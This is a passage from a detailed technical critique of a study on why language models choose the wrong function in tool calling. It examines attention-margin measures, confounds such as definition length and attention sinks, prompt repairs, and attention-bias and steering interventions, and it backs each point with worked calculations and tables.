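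One of the methods they tested averages attention equally over all heads, as Chen's does. Averaging did quite poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of Chen's three models, it was still consistently worse than a method that gives each head its own weight, and it also did worse than that method on a reasoning model distilled into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that averaging was effective for some models and very inaccurate for others, so a good result for Llama wouldn't show that it works for Qwen2.5.

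Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that heads do different jobs. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini has to find the shortest field goal a player kicked in an American football game. One head in layer 19 attends to the player's three distances: 27, 21 and 25 yards. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to seemingly unrelated words. When they averaged attention over all heads, a seemingly arbitrary token got the highest score.

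They therefore learned a coefficient for each head from 2,000 training examples with 32 random ablations each. The weighted combination then predicted the effect of ablations on new examples about as well as methods that run many ablations for each example. It did similarly well when the coefficients were learned from a general set of instructions instead of the task at hand. Attention weights evidently contain good information about what a model uses, but learning which heads to rely on took 64,000 ablated runs, whereas Chen's measure gives every head the same weight.

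This evidence comes from long texts and from attention measured while the model was answering. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for function definitions at the last prompt token, so we don't know whether average attention does better or worse there.

### Why a high weight may not mean use

An attention weight only scales a value vector. According to *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), analysing the weights alone neglects the vectors they multiply, and the length of the weighted vector is a better measure. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the head's output, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4. In a function definition, braces, quotation marks and type labels such as "string" could receive a lot of attention and still contribute very little, but Chen's sum counts them the same way as the description's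 words.

A vector's length isn't enough either, because its direction also matters. In the Lisbon example, the outcome depends on whether the hidden state makes "_current" or "_weather" more likely as the next token. A long vector that raises both logits equally doesn't affect that choice. Multiplying attention by its gradient partly addresses this, because the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test of this by Serrano and Smith, who removed words and measured how quickly the decision flipped. Rankings that combined attention with its gradient predicted a word's importance better than attention alone.

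Attention sinks can change the order of the definitions when we average weights over heads, even though they don't change it within any one head. Suppose one head gives 0.90 to the sink, 0.06 to the correct definition and 0.04 to a distractor, while another gives them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40, with the remaining 0.20 on other tokens. The distractor then averages 0.22 and the correct definition 0.18. If we drop the sink and rescale each head's remaining weights to sum to 1, the correct definition averages 0.47 and the distractor 0.42.

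*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) does rescale in this way when examining individual heads. For an average over heads, it isn't obvious whether to rescale. A head that puts 0.90 of its attention on the sink may be doing almost nothing, and rescaling would then exaggerate its role. Chen also records sink attention only for the first token, so attention to a sink inside a definition, such as a line break, would count as attention to that function.

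### A position holds more than its own token

Each position's hidden state also mixes in information from earlier text, more so with every layer. If get_current_weather is defined first in the prompt, the tokens of get_weather_forecast could carry information about it by the later layers. Attention to get_weather_forecast might then partly retrieve information about get_current_weather. The user's request usually comes after both definitions, so its tokens can also collect information about the matching function. The last prompt token could then get this information from the request without attending to the definition.

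Jain and Wallace found that attention matched gradient measures of importance much more closely when each position held information only about its own word. They compared a recurrent network with an encoder that processes each word separately. On IMDB, the correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.44 with the recurrent network and 0.67 with the word-by-word encoder. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it rose from 0.07 and 0.21 for the two classes to 0.79 and 0.75.

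In current language models this mixing can happen very early. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens, but Not Without Attending* (2026) describes an experiment that blocks only the attention from surrounding words to a name. The models often still referred to the right entity, but in different words. In one case, a model that should have answered "Nobel" answered "Mouse". The models could copy a name exactly only if the surrounding words had attended to it, though one or two layers of this attention were enough. Function calling requires exact copying, because a call to "check_current_weather" fails if the function is named "get_current_weather". The words of a description may therefore help the model reproduce the name that comes before them.

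Chen also tried attention rollout, a method meant to trace information through several layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents what a position carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the results across layers. In Chen's controlled tests, only two of the four models made enough errors to interpret. For Qwen2.5 3B, rollout separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.596, compared with 0.799 for the ordinary margin during the answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 0.501 and 0.679. Rollout still ignores the value vectors, so it may be a bad estimate of what flows through the network. Even so, the only measure in the paper meant to account for mixing gives little support to the link between attention and errors.

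### The heads that matter may disagree with the average

Wu and colleagues observed that in Gemma 3 4B, attention from the last prompt token to the function names rises late in the network, but they treat this as only a correlation. To test which heads affect the choice of function, they used a form of activation patching. They replaced each head's output with its output from a request for a different function, and measured how much the original function's first-token score changed. The two heads with the largest effects were in the middle of the network, earlier than the layers where attention to the names is strongest.

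A few heads also had much more effect than the rest. Summed over ten pairs of functions, the effect of the strongest of Gemma's 272 heads was about 24 times the average, and the top five heads accounted for 22% of the total. In Qwen 3 4B, which has 1,152 heads, the strongest had about 20 times the average effect, but the top five accounted for only 6%, so the choice seems to be spread across more heads. Chen's average gives Gemma's strongest head the same 1/272 weight as every other head.

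This leaves open an explanation that Chen's measurements can't exclude. Consider a model with 100 heads, four of which largely determine the function name:

| | Correct definition | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from each of the 4 decisive heads | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Attention from each of the other 96 heads | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Average over all 100 heads | 0.062 | 0.060 |

The correct definition gets the most attention on average, so this case would count as high attention on the correct function. But the decisive heads give the distractor three times as much attention, which causes the model to name it. The error would then lie in attention, and the later layers would be working properly. Most of the 198 failures may not happen this way, but the 80% figure is as compatible with this explanation as with a faulty readout.

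### Longer definitions have larger margins

The bias towards long definitions affects the attention margin as well as the ranking. Chen describes the margin as cancelling the influence of attention sinks and of the correct function's position. It doesn't cancel length. If every token receives the same weight *w*, then

attention margin = w × (length of the correct definition − average length of the distractors)

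Suppose *w* is 0.001, the correct definition has 120 tokens and each distractor has 40. The margin is then 0.08, even though the model attends equally to every token. That is larger than the average margins of 0.027 to 0.045 in Chen's controlled tests. If the lengths are swapped, the margin is −0.08.

Dividing attention by the number of tokens would remove this effect but could introduce another. If a long definition had one relevant sentence followed by a dozen optional parameters, the parameters would lower its average attention per token, even if the model had fully used the relevant sentence.

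### The check for name copying

Because some heads attend to a function's name while copying it, the margin during the answer could separate successes from failures just by detecting which name the model wrote. Chen tested this by leaving out name tokens, first from the positions where attention starts and then from the positions it goes to:

| Tokens left out | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.893 |
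| Name tokens in the answer | 0.876 |
| Name tokens in the definitions | 0.895 |
| Both | 0.877 |

The drop from 0.893 to 0.877 is about 4% of the separation above chance. For Qwen2.5 7B, leaving out the name tokens raised the value from 0.824 to 0.905. Direct copying of the name evidently explains little of the result.

The check doesn't remove the other effects of having chosen a function. The argument tokens are still measured, and when the model calls the wrong function, they would draw attention to that function's definition and shrink the margin, even if attention had played no part in the choice. Because of mixing, the remaining tokens in the answer and the definitions may also carry information about the name.

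At the last prompt token, where none of these effects can arise, the AUROC in the same run was 0.787 (95% confidence interval 0.731 to 0.840). So about a quarter of the separation that remains after the name check appears only once the answer begins. Some of this difference may reflect real processing as the model writes, but without further tests we can't count it as evidence about what caused the choice.

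### Controls that would strengthen the claim

Length is the easiest problem to control. An experimenter could rewrite the definitions to have the same number of tokens, or compare requests across the many BFCL tasks that share a list of functions. In those tasks, a definition that is correct for one request is a distractor for another, with the same length and wording. If it receives more attention when it is correct, length can't be the reason.

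Comparing the real request with a neutral one would help correct for anything else that makes a definition attract attention regardless of what the user wants. Suppose the correct definition gets 0.09 and a distractor gets 0.06 with the real request, but they get 0.08 and 0.03 with "Thank you, that's all". The real request adds 0.01 to the correct definition and 0.03 to the distractor, so the distractor gains more even though it still gets less attention overall. Subtracting the neutral request's weights would also remove much of the effect of position and of any attention sinks inside the definitions. The neutral request should be about as long as the real one, because extra tokens also take some of the attention.

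Researchers should choose the heads using a causal test, such as Wu and colleagues' patching, on separate tasks. Separate tasks matter because a head's behaviour can change with the input. Earlier work had labelled one head as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that across 150 ordinary texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. Chen's ranking could then be repeated using only the heads that reliably affect the function name. If those heads also attend most to the correct definition when the model names another function, it becomes much less likely that a few misdirected heads explain the error.

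The most informative control would be to block attention to the correct function's description in the failures, leave its name visible so that the model can still write it, and measure how far the name's logit falls. Blocking attention from only the last prompt token would test what the model reads directly at that point, while blocking it from every position after the description would also remove what the request's tokens had picked up. The same test on the distractor's description would provide a comparison. Attention isn't blocked this way in training, so a small change in the logit wouldn't mean much by itself. If the logit hardly moved in failures but fell sharply in successes, the high attention in failures probably carried little useful information, and the problem would lie before the readout. If it fell just as sharply in both, the model was using the correct description but still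 gave another name a higher logit, as Chen believes.

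## Does repairing the prompt correct the choice?

Chen tried two repairs to the prompt, and neither made the models noticeably more accurate. Both were mild edits, though. Other researchers have shifted models' choices a lot by changing the functions' names, their descriptions or how many are listed, but nobody seems to have tried those changes on Chen's 198 failures.

### Reordering and duplicating the correct function

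Chen ran both repairs on the same 900 BFCL trials, again under constrained scoring. One repair moved the correct function to the top of the list, and the other listed it twice. The experimenter has to know the correct function to make these edits, but the model still has to identify it.

| Repair | Failures corrected (of 198) | Successes broken (of 702) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0% |
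| Correct function first | 18.2% (36) | 5.1% (36) | 78.0% |
| Correct function twice | 16.7% (33) | 4.1% (29) | 78.4% |

The counts in brackets follow from Chen's percentages. In the abstract, Chen gives the recovery as at most 23%, presumably the highest figure for any one model.

If the models had overlooked the correct function, placing it more prominently in the prompt should have helped, but the prompt edits had little effect. Chen thinks this is because they leave the attention margin unchanged. Interventions inside the network corrected 59% to 91% of the same failures, so Chen concludes that the prompt already contained what the models needed and that the fault lies in the decision readout.

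The paper doesn't give margins for the edited prompts, but its controlled tests suggest that the edits would change them. In those tests, the average margin was about two thirds higher with the correct function at the top of the list than in the middle. If moving the function had a similar effect on BFCL, either the increase was too small to affect the choice or the margin matters less than Chen's account requires.

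A simpler explanation for the equal numbers of fixes and breaks is that, in some trials, the correct name probably scores only slightly above or below a rival. Any small change to the prompt, even an extra line break, would shift both scores a little and reverse some of these near-ties. If the correct name is narrowly ahead about as often as it is narrowly behind, about as many answers will change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The percentage of failures fixed is higher than the percentage of successes broken only because there are 3.5 times as many successes as failures.

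If each of the 72 answers that changed after reordering was equally likely to be a fix or a break, the number of fixes and the number of breaks would differ by no more than about 17 in 95% of experiments, which is 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. The real effect of reordering is therefore probably small in either direction, although the trials overlap too much for this estimate to be exact.

This partly supports Chen, because the 36 fixes are poor evidence that position caused those errors. Even 18.2% may therefore exaggerate what reordering achieves. But an edit that acts like a random disturbance also can't show whether a better prompt would help. Swapping two distractors while leaving the correct function in place would show how many answers change from disturbance alone, but Chen doesn't report such a test.

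Reordering may also have left many prompts unchanged. The 21% chance rate suggests lists of about five functions. If the functions were in random order, the correct one was already at the top in about 40 of the 198 failures, and reordering corrected about 23% of the rest.

Constrained scoring is another reason to expect these edits to fix few failures. In at least 131 of the failures, the original prompt was enough for the same model to name the correct function when writing freely. If a distractor won because of its long name, moving a definition wouldn't change that. We would therefore expect low recovery from either a faulty readout or a faulty scoring method.

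### Changing names and descriptions

Wording can change choices much more than Chen's edits did. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected ten groups of five real services that do the same job, such as weather forecasting or translation, and generated 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each service appeared once in each position. Seven models reasoned briefly and then made at most one call.

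Blankenstein and colleagues then altered the services' names, descriptions and parameters, and measured how far the choices moved. If *p_i* is the share of calls that service *i* received before the change and *q_i* its share afterwards, then

shift = ½ · Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

Suppose one weather service receives 60% of the calls and the other four receive 10% each. If a new description evens this out to 20% each, the shift is 0.4, because 40% of the calls have moved to a different service.

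For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average shifts were:

| Change to the prompt | Shift |
|---|---|
| Random text for all descriptions and parameter descriptions | 0.450 |
| Random text for the most popular service's description only | 0.419 |
| Most and least popular services swap descriptions | 0.338 |

Replacing everything, including the names, with random text had an even larger effect. Changing only the names had a smaller and less consistent effect, and changing only the parameter descriptions had the smallest. GPT-3.5 Turbo was less sensitive than Gemini, with an average shift of 0.234 over all the changes, compared with 0.310. The effects varied a lot between groups of services, and in some groups a new description barely changed the choices.

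The experiment shows that descriptions influence which function a model calls, but it doesn't test whether changing them corrects errors. All five services could answer the request, so none of the choices was wrong. A phrase that decides between five equally good services may have little effect when one function clearly fits better. Most of the changes also destroyed information, so they show that a bad description can drive calls away from a service but don't show that a better one would correct a mistake.

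Some of the models' preferences also came from outside the prompt. Similarity between a request and a description was the best predictor of popularity, but a linear model with all seven tested features explained less than 40% of the variation. When the researchers trained Qwen3 8B further on about 3.5 million tokens filled with one service's details, that service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A preference learned in training could survive a change to the prompt.

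The renaming experiment by Lee and colleagues does have correct answers. They gave each function the name that the model tended to propose for it, and also had two people with software engineering backgrounds write more intuitive names. The results below come from the part of MetaTool that asks models to distinguish functions with overlapping purposes.

| Model | Original names | Model's own names | Names written by people |
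|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.7% | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6% | 64.1% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.0% | 65.7% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 70.4% | 69.3% |

Renaming the functions with the model's own names reduced errors by 23% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11% for Qwen2.5 7B, after subtracting any new errors the names caused. Reordering produced no comparable net reduction across Chen's three models, which included these two. Renaming therefore reduces errors more than reordering does, at least on functions as hard to tell apart as these, but most of the errors remain.

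Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.1 points with function names proposed by Qwen2.5 7B, almost as much as the 8.9 points it gained with names it proposed itself. Clearer names may help any model tell the functions apart, which would point to a fault in the prompt. But Lee and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text tend to choose similar names, so the new names could also be easier for both models to write.

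Renaming also raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on RoTBench, a test with 568 functions, from 58.1% to 68.6%. That result is weaker evidence about how models choose between listed functions. When Lee and colleagues restricted Qwen2.5 7B to valid function names, without renaming anything, its score on the same test rose from 49.5% to 78.1%. Many of its errors there must have been invented names or badly formatted calls.

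Rewriting descriptions had mixed results. Lee and colleagues tried EasyTool, an existing method that clarifies the descriptions but keeps the names. It helped some of the Qwen models, but Llama 3.2 3B scored 45.3% on the overlapping functions, about ten points lower than with the original descriptions.

### Shortening the list

Chen's own controlled tests suggest that the length of the list matters. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy fell from 55% to 37% as the list grew. Chen's wording is terse, but the lists apparently had 12 and 20 functions, since Chen says in the same passage that the usual lists of six produce too few failures to study.

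A longer list adds more text, but because these tests used constrained scoring, it also adds more names that could be chosen for their high average score. Chen's main library contains only 24 functions. If the longer lists come from that library, a list of 20 includes most of it, and probably more of the functions that resemble the correct one than a shorter list would. Blankenstein and colleagues found that the choice depended more on which functions were in the list than on how many there were.

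Removing distractors can make a large difference in tasks with several steps. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 functions, eight of them distractors. For each type of task, they used earlier runs to measure how much less likely the model's answer became when they removed a function's output. They kept the functions whose output mattered most, an average of 2.8 to 6.8 depending on the model.

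Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 82.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 77.7% to 84.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, which means 44% and 32% fewer failed tasks, respectively. As the full list grew from 30 to 240 functions, Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy fell to 34.5%, but it stayed at 53.8% or above with the shortened list. These scores are for whole tasks, so some of the improvement may have come from better arguments or fewer unnecessary steps. Zhang and colleagues also used correct answers from the earlier requests to decide how many functions to keep.

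Shortening a list helps only if the needed functions stay in it. When Zhang and colleagues picked functions by keyword search, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy dropped to 40.0%. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, found the same problem in 102 simulated tasks with calendars, email and files. They tested four models with a library of 100 functions:

| Functions the model could see | Average number | Tasks completed |
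|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% |
| Only those on the shortest path to the goal | 1.9 | 99% |
| Only the next one on that path | 1 | 99% |

The last row isn't evidence of better selection, because Babu and Iyer told the models to choose exactly one of the visible functions and only one was visible. Their filter also used the task's goal and a description of what each function needs and produces, so it could determine the next step without the model. With an average of 1.9 functions visible, the models did have some choice, and they almost always chose correctly.

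The full list hindered only some models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite completed every task with all 100 functions visible, while Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48%, rising to 94% when it saw only the next function. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) tested the same next-step filter against six kinds of distractor, and models still failed between 9.4% and 15.6% of the tasks.

In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to a single BFCL choice. They pooled 370 BFCL functions and ranked them by how well their text matched each of 120 requests. They then showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 either the top five or a list whose length a small trained program chose for each request. These adaptive lists averaged 2.2 functions.

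| | Adaptive list | Five functions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct function in the list | 76.9% | 84.2% |
| Correct choice when it was in the list | 93.1% | 87.1% |
| Correct choice over all requests | 71.7% | 73.3% |

Claude chose more accurately from the shorter adaptive lists, but the two accuracy figures cover different requests because the adaptive lists left out the correct function more often. This is clearest for the 23 requests where the correct function ranked second to fifth. When the correct function was in the list, Claude chose it 76.8% of the time from the adaptive lists and 60.9% from the lists of five. But the adaptive lists included it for only 62.3% of these requests, so Claude chose correctly for about 11 of them, compared with 14 using the lists of five.

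A shorter list also makes a correct guess more likely. A model choosing at random would be right half the time with two functions and a fifth of the time with five. Better accuracy after removing distractors therefore doesn't show that the model uses the correct definition better.

### Moving a function within the list

Researchers had good reason to suspect that the correct function's position in the prompt mattered. Liu and colleagues found that language models often use information at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle, an effect they called "lost in the middle". Chen found the same pattern in the attention margins from the controlled tests, which averaged 0.0449 when the correct function came first, 0.0271 when it was in the middle and 0.0405 when it came last.

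The models rarely chose wrongly in these tests, so the dip in the middle was evidently too small to affect such easy choices. Judging by the figures, moving a function from the end of the list to the top would raise its margin by only 0.0044, so Chen's reordering may have done very little for correct functions that were already last.

*Fortify the Shortest Stave in Attention* (2023) links dips in attention at certain positions to failed function calls. Chen describes a method, Attention Buckets, that runs the model several times in parallel with different position-encoding settings, then combines the results. Each setting puts the dips in different places, so a definition that gets little attention in one run can get more in another. With this method, an open model matched GPT-4 on ToolBench, a test built from thousands of real services.

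That result makes it harder to dismiss position in general, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with Chen's. Chen's BFCL prompts were mostly short, so a model was unlikely to miss a definition because of where it appeared. The repair might still help with long lists, even if it does nothing for short ones.

Position affected which functions the models called in *BiasBusters*. Blankenstein and colleagues used the same formula as before to measure how far the calls were from being spread evenly over the five positions. The scores ranged from 0.168 for Qwen3 235B to 0.504 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A model that called the first function 70% of the time and divided its other calls equally would score about 0.5. The models tended to call functions near the top more often, especially when they didn't strongly favor a particular service.

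If Chen's models had shared this preference, moving the correct function to the top should have fixed more errors than it caused. It didn't, perhaps because Chen tested different models, scored fixed names and didn't let the models reason. A preference for the top of the list also makes it hard to explain the 36 correct choices that became wrong. They are easier to explain as near-ties that a small disturbance reversed.

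### Stronger tests of the prompt

Chen's comparison is uneven because the internal interventions push the model directly towards the correct function, while the prompt edits only make that function's definition somewhat more prominent. A fairer test would apply stronger prompt repairs to the same 198 failures and 702 successes, and compare each repair with a harmless edit of similar size. It would also include the roughly 67 free-generation failures, where averaging over name tokens can't be the cause.

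One such repair is to rewrite the correct function's description but keep its name, so that the correct output stays the same. Whoever rewrites it shouldn't see the user's request, because copying words from the request would give away the answer. If the new descriptions corrected many failures and broke few successes, the original wording was probably part of the problem. The readout could still be at fault too, since clearer information might compensate for a weak readout. If the new descriptions made little difference, that would be much better evidence against a prompt fault than the reordering result, but only if they were actually clearer. The EasyTool results show that this isn't guaranteed. People could check by trying to pick the correct function from the descriptions alone.

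Removing distractors needs more care, because the model can't repeat its mistake if the function it wrongly chose is gone, so a correction would reveal little. A more useful test keeps that function and the correct one and removes the rest. If the model then chooses correctly more often than a harmless edit could explain, the crowded list probably caused the error. If it still makes the same mistake with two functions left, crowding can't be the cause, and the error comes from either the similarity of the two definitions or the readout.

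With constrained scoring, the experimenter could also delete the wrong function's definition from the prompt but still score its name. If that name still scored highest, its advantage couldn't depend on the definition. The likely causes would be the length of the name, the forced format or a habit from training.

The most direct repair is to name the correct function in the prompt, for example with "Use get_current_weather for this request". Chen tested a one-line hint, but it named whichever function an attention-based selector recommended, and the test measured complete calls under free generation. If a model still gave another name the highest score after an explicit instruction, the fault would almost certainly lie in the readout or the scoring method. Following the instruction would show that the model can produce the correct name when it doesn't have to choose, but not why it chose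 wrongly before. Success would still weaken Chen's contrast between the prompt and the readout, because it would show that a prompt edit can also correct these failures when it contains the same information as the internal interventions.

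## Does changing the model's internal state correct the choice?

Changing the model's internal state usually corrects the choice. Chen's two strongest interventions each corrected 180 of the 198 failures and turned fewer than 20 of the 702 successes into failures. But both use the answer from the dataset, and one is strong enough to hide almost everything in the prompt except the correct definition. The results show that an experimenter can control the choice from inside the network, but they are much weaker evidence about why the model chose wrongly.

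### Three oracle interventions

Chen tested three oracle interventions, in which the experimenter looks up the correct function and pushes the model towards it. Chen ran them on the same 900 BFCL trials as the prompt repairs, again under constrained scoring.

The attention bias changes the scores that softmax turns into attention weights. Chen adds a constant δ to the score of every token in the correct definition and leaves the other scores alone:

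s'_j = s_j + δ if token *j* belongs to the correct definition, and s'_j = s_j otherwise

This happens in every head of every layer and at every position, including the tokens of the user's request. In the main test, δ is 8.

The steering vector changes the hidden state directly. Researchers often build one by averaging the model's hidden states over one set of examples and subtracting the average over a contrasting set. They then add the result to the hidden state while the model runs. Chen's vector points towards the correct function, but the paper doesn't report how Chen built it, how strong it was or which layer it was added to.

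The logit bias raises the logits of the correct function's name at the end of the computation. Chen also repeated the attention bias while excluding the tokens of the function's name from it, so only the rest of the definition received extra attention. The counts in brackets below are calculated from Chen's percentages.

| Intervention | Failures corrected (of 198) | Successes broken (of 702) | Accuracy |
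|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0% |
| Attention bias of 8 | 90.9% (180) | 2.7% (19) | 95.9% |
| Steering vector | 90.9% (180) | 1.9% (13) | 96.6% |
| Logit bias | 59.1% (117) | 0% (0) | 91.0% |
| Attention bias of 8, name excluded | 43.9% (87) | 38.7% (272) | 57.4% |

The first three interventions corrected far more failures than the prompt repairs, which corrected at most 18.2%. But many of these corrections matter only under constrained scoring, because the models get at least 131 of the 198 failures right when they write freely. At least 113 of the attention bias's 180 corrections were therefore for tasks the model could already do, even if all 18 failures it left uncorrected were among those 131.

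The logit bias result is the hardest to interpret. If Chen added the bias only when scoring the correct name, it could never turn a right choice into a wrong one, so the zero in the damage column is guaranteed. A large enough bias would also correct every failure. The 59.1% therefore shows only that the correct name trailed by less than the bias in 117 failures, and Chen doesn't report its size. A name that had lost only because of its length would also count as corrected.

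Chen included the test without the name because the attention bias might work by helping the model copy the name from the prompt. The bias still corrected 43.9% of the failures, compared with about 21% for random choice, so copying can't be the whole explanation. But the bias also broke three times as many choices as it fixed, and overall accuracy fell by about 20 points, possibly because a strong bias on the description takes attention away from the name as well as from the distractors. That would make it harder for the model to connect the description with its name.

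### The choice follows the bias in both directions

In 13,440 controlled trials with four models, Chen also set the attention bias to seven values from −12 to +12 and applied it to either the correct definition or a distractor. As the bias on the correct definition rose from lowest to highest, the share of correct choices rose from 19% to 97%, and the average probability of the correct function rose from 0.18 to 0.90. When Chen boosted a distractor instead, the correct function's average probability fell to 0.02.

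At the low end of this range, a bias of −12 almost entirely stops the models from attending to the correct definition. They then choose the correct function 19% of the time, close to the 17% expected from guessing among six functions. At least in these tests, the models evidently needed to attend to the correct definition to choose it.

Chen measured how consistently the probability of the correct function changed with the bias, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the probability rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. Across the four models, the correlation was between 0.857 and 0.964 when Chen boosted the correct function, and between −0.893 and −1 when Chen boosted a distractor. Chen repeated the correct-function test with three random seeds on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the correlation was 0.964 every time for both models.

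Chen slightly overstates the result by calling the relationship monotonic across ten models. With seven strengths, a correlation of 0.964 means that two neighbouring strengths are in the wrong order. The larger models were less regular when Chen boosted the correct function, with correlations of 0.607 for Qwen2.5 14B and 0.643 for Qwen2.5 32B. When Chen boosted a distractor, the correlation for Zephyr 7B was only −0.464. The general direction is the same in all ten models, which range from 3 to 32 billion parameters, but more bias doesn't always help, and the highest strengths may do some harm in the largest models.

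Two more recent models responded similarly. The share of correct choices rose from 17.1% to 100% for Qwen3 8B, and from 15.8% to 100% for a version of Llama trained specifically for function calling. In the scripted tau-bench conversations, the bias also raised the probability of the correct function from 0.06 to 0.85.

Phi-3.5-mini's probability for the correct function stayed at 0.164 whatever the strength or target of the bias, because the bias never reached the model. Chen applies the bias through the attention mask, a grid of numbers that the software adds to the attention scores. The mask normally contains zeros for positions that a token can attend to and very large negative numbers for later positions, which it can't. Chen puts δ in the columns of the chosen definition, but the code for Phi-3.5-mini ignores a mask supplied in this form. The unchanged probability is therefore not evidence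 about how Phi-3.5-mini uses attention.

### The late layers respond best

If the fault lies in the decision readout, an intervention should work best late in the network. Chen tested this with Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B by applying a bias of 8 to one quarter of the layers at a time.

| Layers with the bias | Average probability of the correct function | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.666 | 81.7% |
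| Last quarter | 0.914 | 99.2% |
| All | 0.773 | 84.2% |

In the first and second quarters, the bias made the result worse, lowering the probability to about a third. Chen doesn't give figures for the third quarter.

Biasing attention toward the correct definition improves the choice much more when the bias is applied only in the last quarter of the layers than when it is applied in all of them. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the fault occurs late in the network. In the early layers, the hidden states are still taking shape, and forcing every position to attend to a single definition may prevent the model from representing what the request means. By the last quarter, this processing is mostly done.

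However, even if an edit to the late layers corrects the choice, the error may have arisen earlier. A strong edit near the output will often succeed wherever the error arose, because few layers remain to counteract it. Wu and colleagues found that the heads with the most influence on function choice were in the middle of Gemma 3 4B. They studied a different model and patched heads instead of biasing attention, but their result suggests that the layers most sensitive to a large bias may not be the ones that normally determine the choice.

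Chen calls the attention bias a "readout-side" intervention, but it changes how much information the model takes from each definition. Even when applied in the last quarter of the layers, the bias leaves the later computation the same and changes the information that computation receives. The same bias would also repair the error if those layers had been getting too little information from the correct definition.

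### How large a bias of 8 is

Suppose the correct definition receives a share *a* of one head's attention. Adding δ to its scores multiplies their exponentials by e^δ, while all the other exponentials stay the same. After softmax, the new share is

a' = a·e^δ / (a·e^δ + 1 − a)

This calculation uses a starting share of 5%, which is in the range of the toy examples earlier, and one of 0.1%, for a head that almost ignores the definition:

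| Bias | Multiplier e^δ | New share, starting from 5% | New share, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 28% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 51% | 2% |
| 4 | 55 | 74% | 5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.4% | 75% |
| 12 | 162,755 | 99.99% | 99.4% |

With a bias of 8, everything else in the prompt shares the remaining 0.6% of the attention. A distractor that had 4% drops to about 0.03%, and the share for the user's request shrinks by the same factor. These figures are only a guide, because the real shares vary between heads and change as the altered hidden states move up through the layers. But with this bias, the model can clearly read almost nothing except one function definition.

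With the attention bias applied, a model could name the correct function without knowing what the user wanted, just as it could if all the distractors were deleted from the prompt. This weakens Chen's contrast between repairing the prompt and repairing the readout, because moving a definition to the top of the list is a much smaller change than deleting every distractor.

Chen took the method from *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to make a model follow an instruction more reliably. Guardieiro and colleagues tried multipliers between 1 and 20, so their largest bias was about 3 (ln 20). Chen's multiplier of 2,981 is about 150 times their largest.

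Guardieiro and colleagues also explain why a bias can be too large. In their theoretical model, the instruction competes with the rest of the prompt, and boosting it makes it harder for the other text to override it. Past a certain point, the boost suppresses details the model needs to answer. They justify applying the bias to every head partly on the grounds that a small bias should barely change a head that pays almost no attention to the instruction. The figures in the table fit this argument for a bias of 3, which raises a share of 0.1% to just 2%. But a bias of 8 raises it to 75%, so heads that had nothing to do with the definition would now read mostly from it.

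If the bias only hid everything except the correct definition, applying it in all layers should have worked about as well as applying it in the last quarter, but it worked much worse. When Chen extended the lists to 20 functions, a bias of 8 apparently gave only 68% to 79% correct choices, although the calculation suggests that the correct definition would still have had nearly all the attention. The disturbance to the early layers may explain both results. Constrained scoring could also contribute, since a wrong name can get a high average score even if the model hardly attends to its definition.

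### Chen's reply: a small margin and a threshold

Chen accepts that changing attention seems an odd way to repair a readout fault. Chen proposes that the bias widens the small margin, which the later layers had underweighted, until it crosses a threshold and the model outputs the correct function name.

Failures may happen because the margin is just below a threshold that successes normally pass, but the size of the bias makes this hard to test. In the illustrative shares from earlier, the correct definition had 6% of the attention in a failure and 9% in a success. A bias of 0.44 would be enough to turn 6% into 9%, so if the threshold explanation is right, biases of about this size should correct many failures. Chen's smallest positive bias in these tests was 4, which Chen found too weak on the BFCL tasks even though it would raise a share of 5% to 74%. No natural margin in the paper is close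 to that large. The threshold, if there is one, seems to be far above the attention that correct functions normally receive.

The failures might need such a large bias for a simpler reason. Some distractors may lead under constrained scoring only because their names are long, and the bias has to overcome that lead too. When the models write freely, a bias of 8 breaks most of their correct names and a much smaller one works better, as one would expect if constrained scoring had created much of the need for a large bias.

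The tests on distractors raise another difficulty for Chen's explanation. A distractor usually receives less attention than the correct function, so its margin is negative, yet boosting it also overturns the choice. If a distractor starts with 3% of the attention, a bias of 8 raises its share to 98.9%. The bias can therefore create a lead for any function the experimenter selects, not just amplify an existing one.

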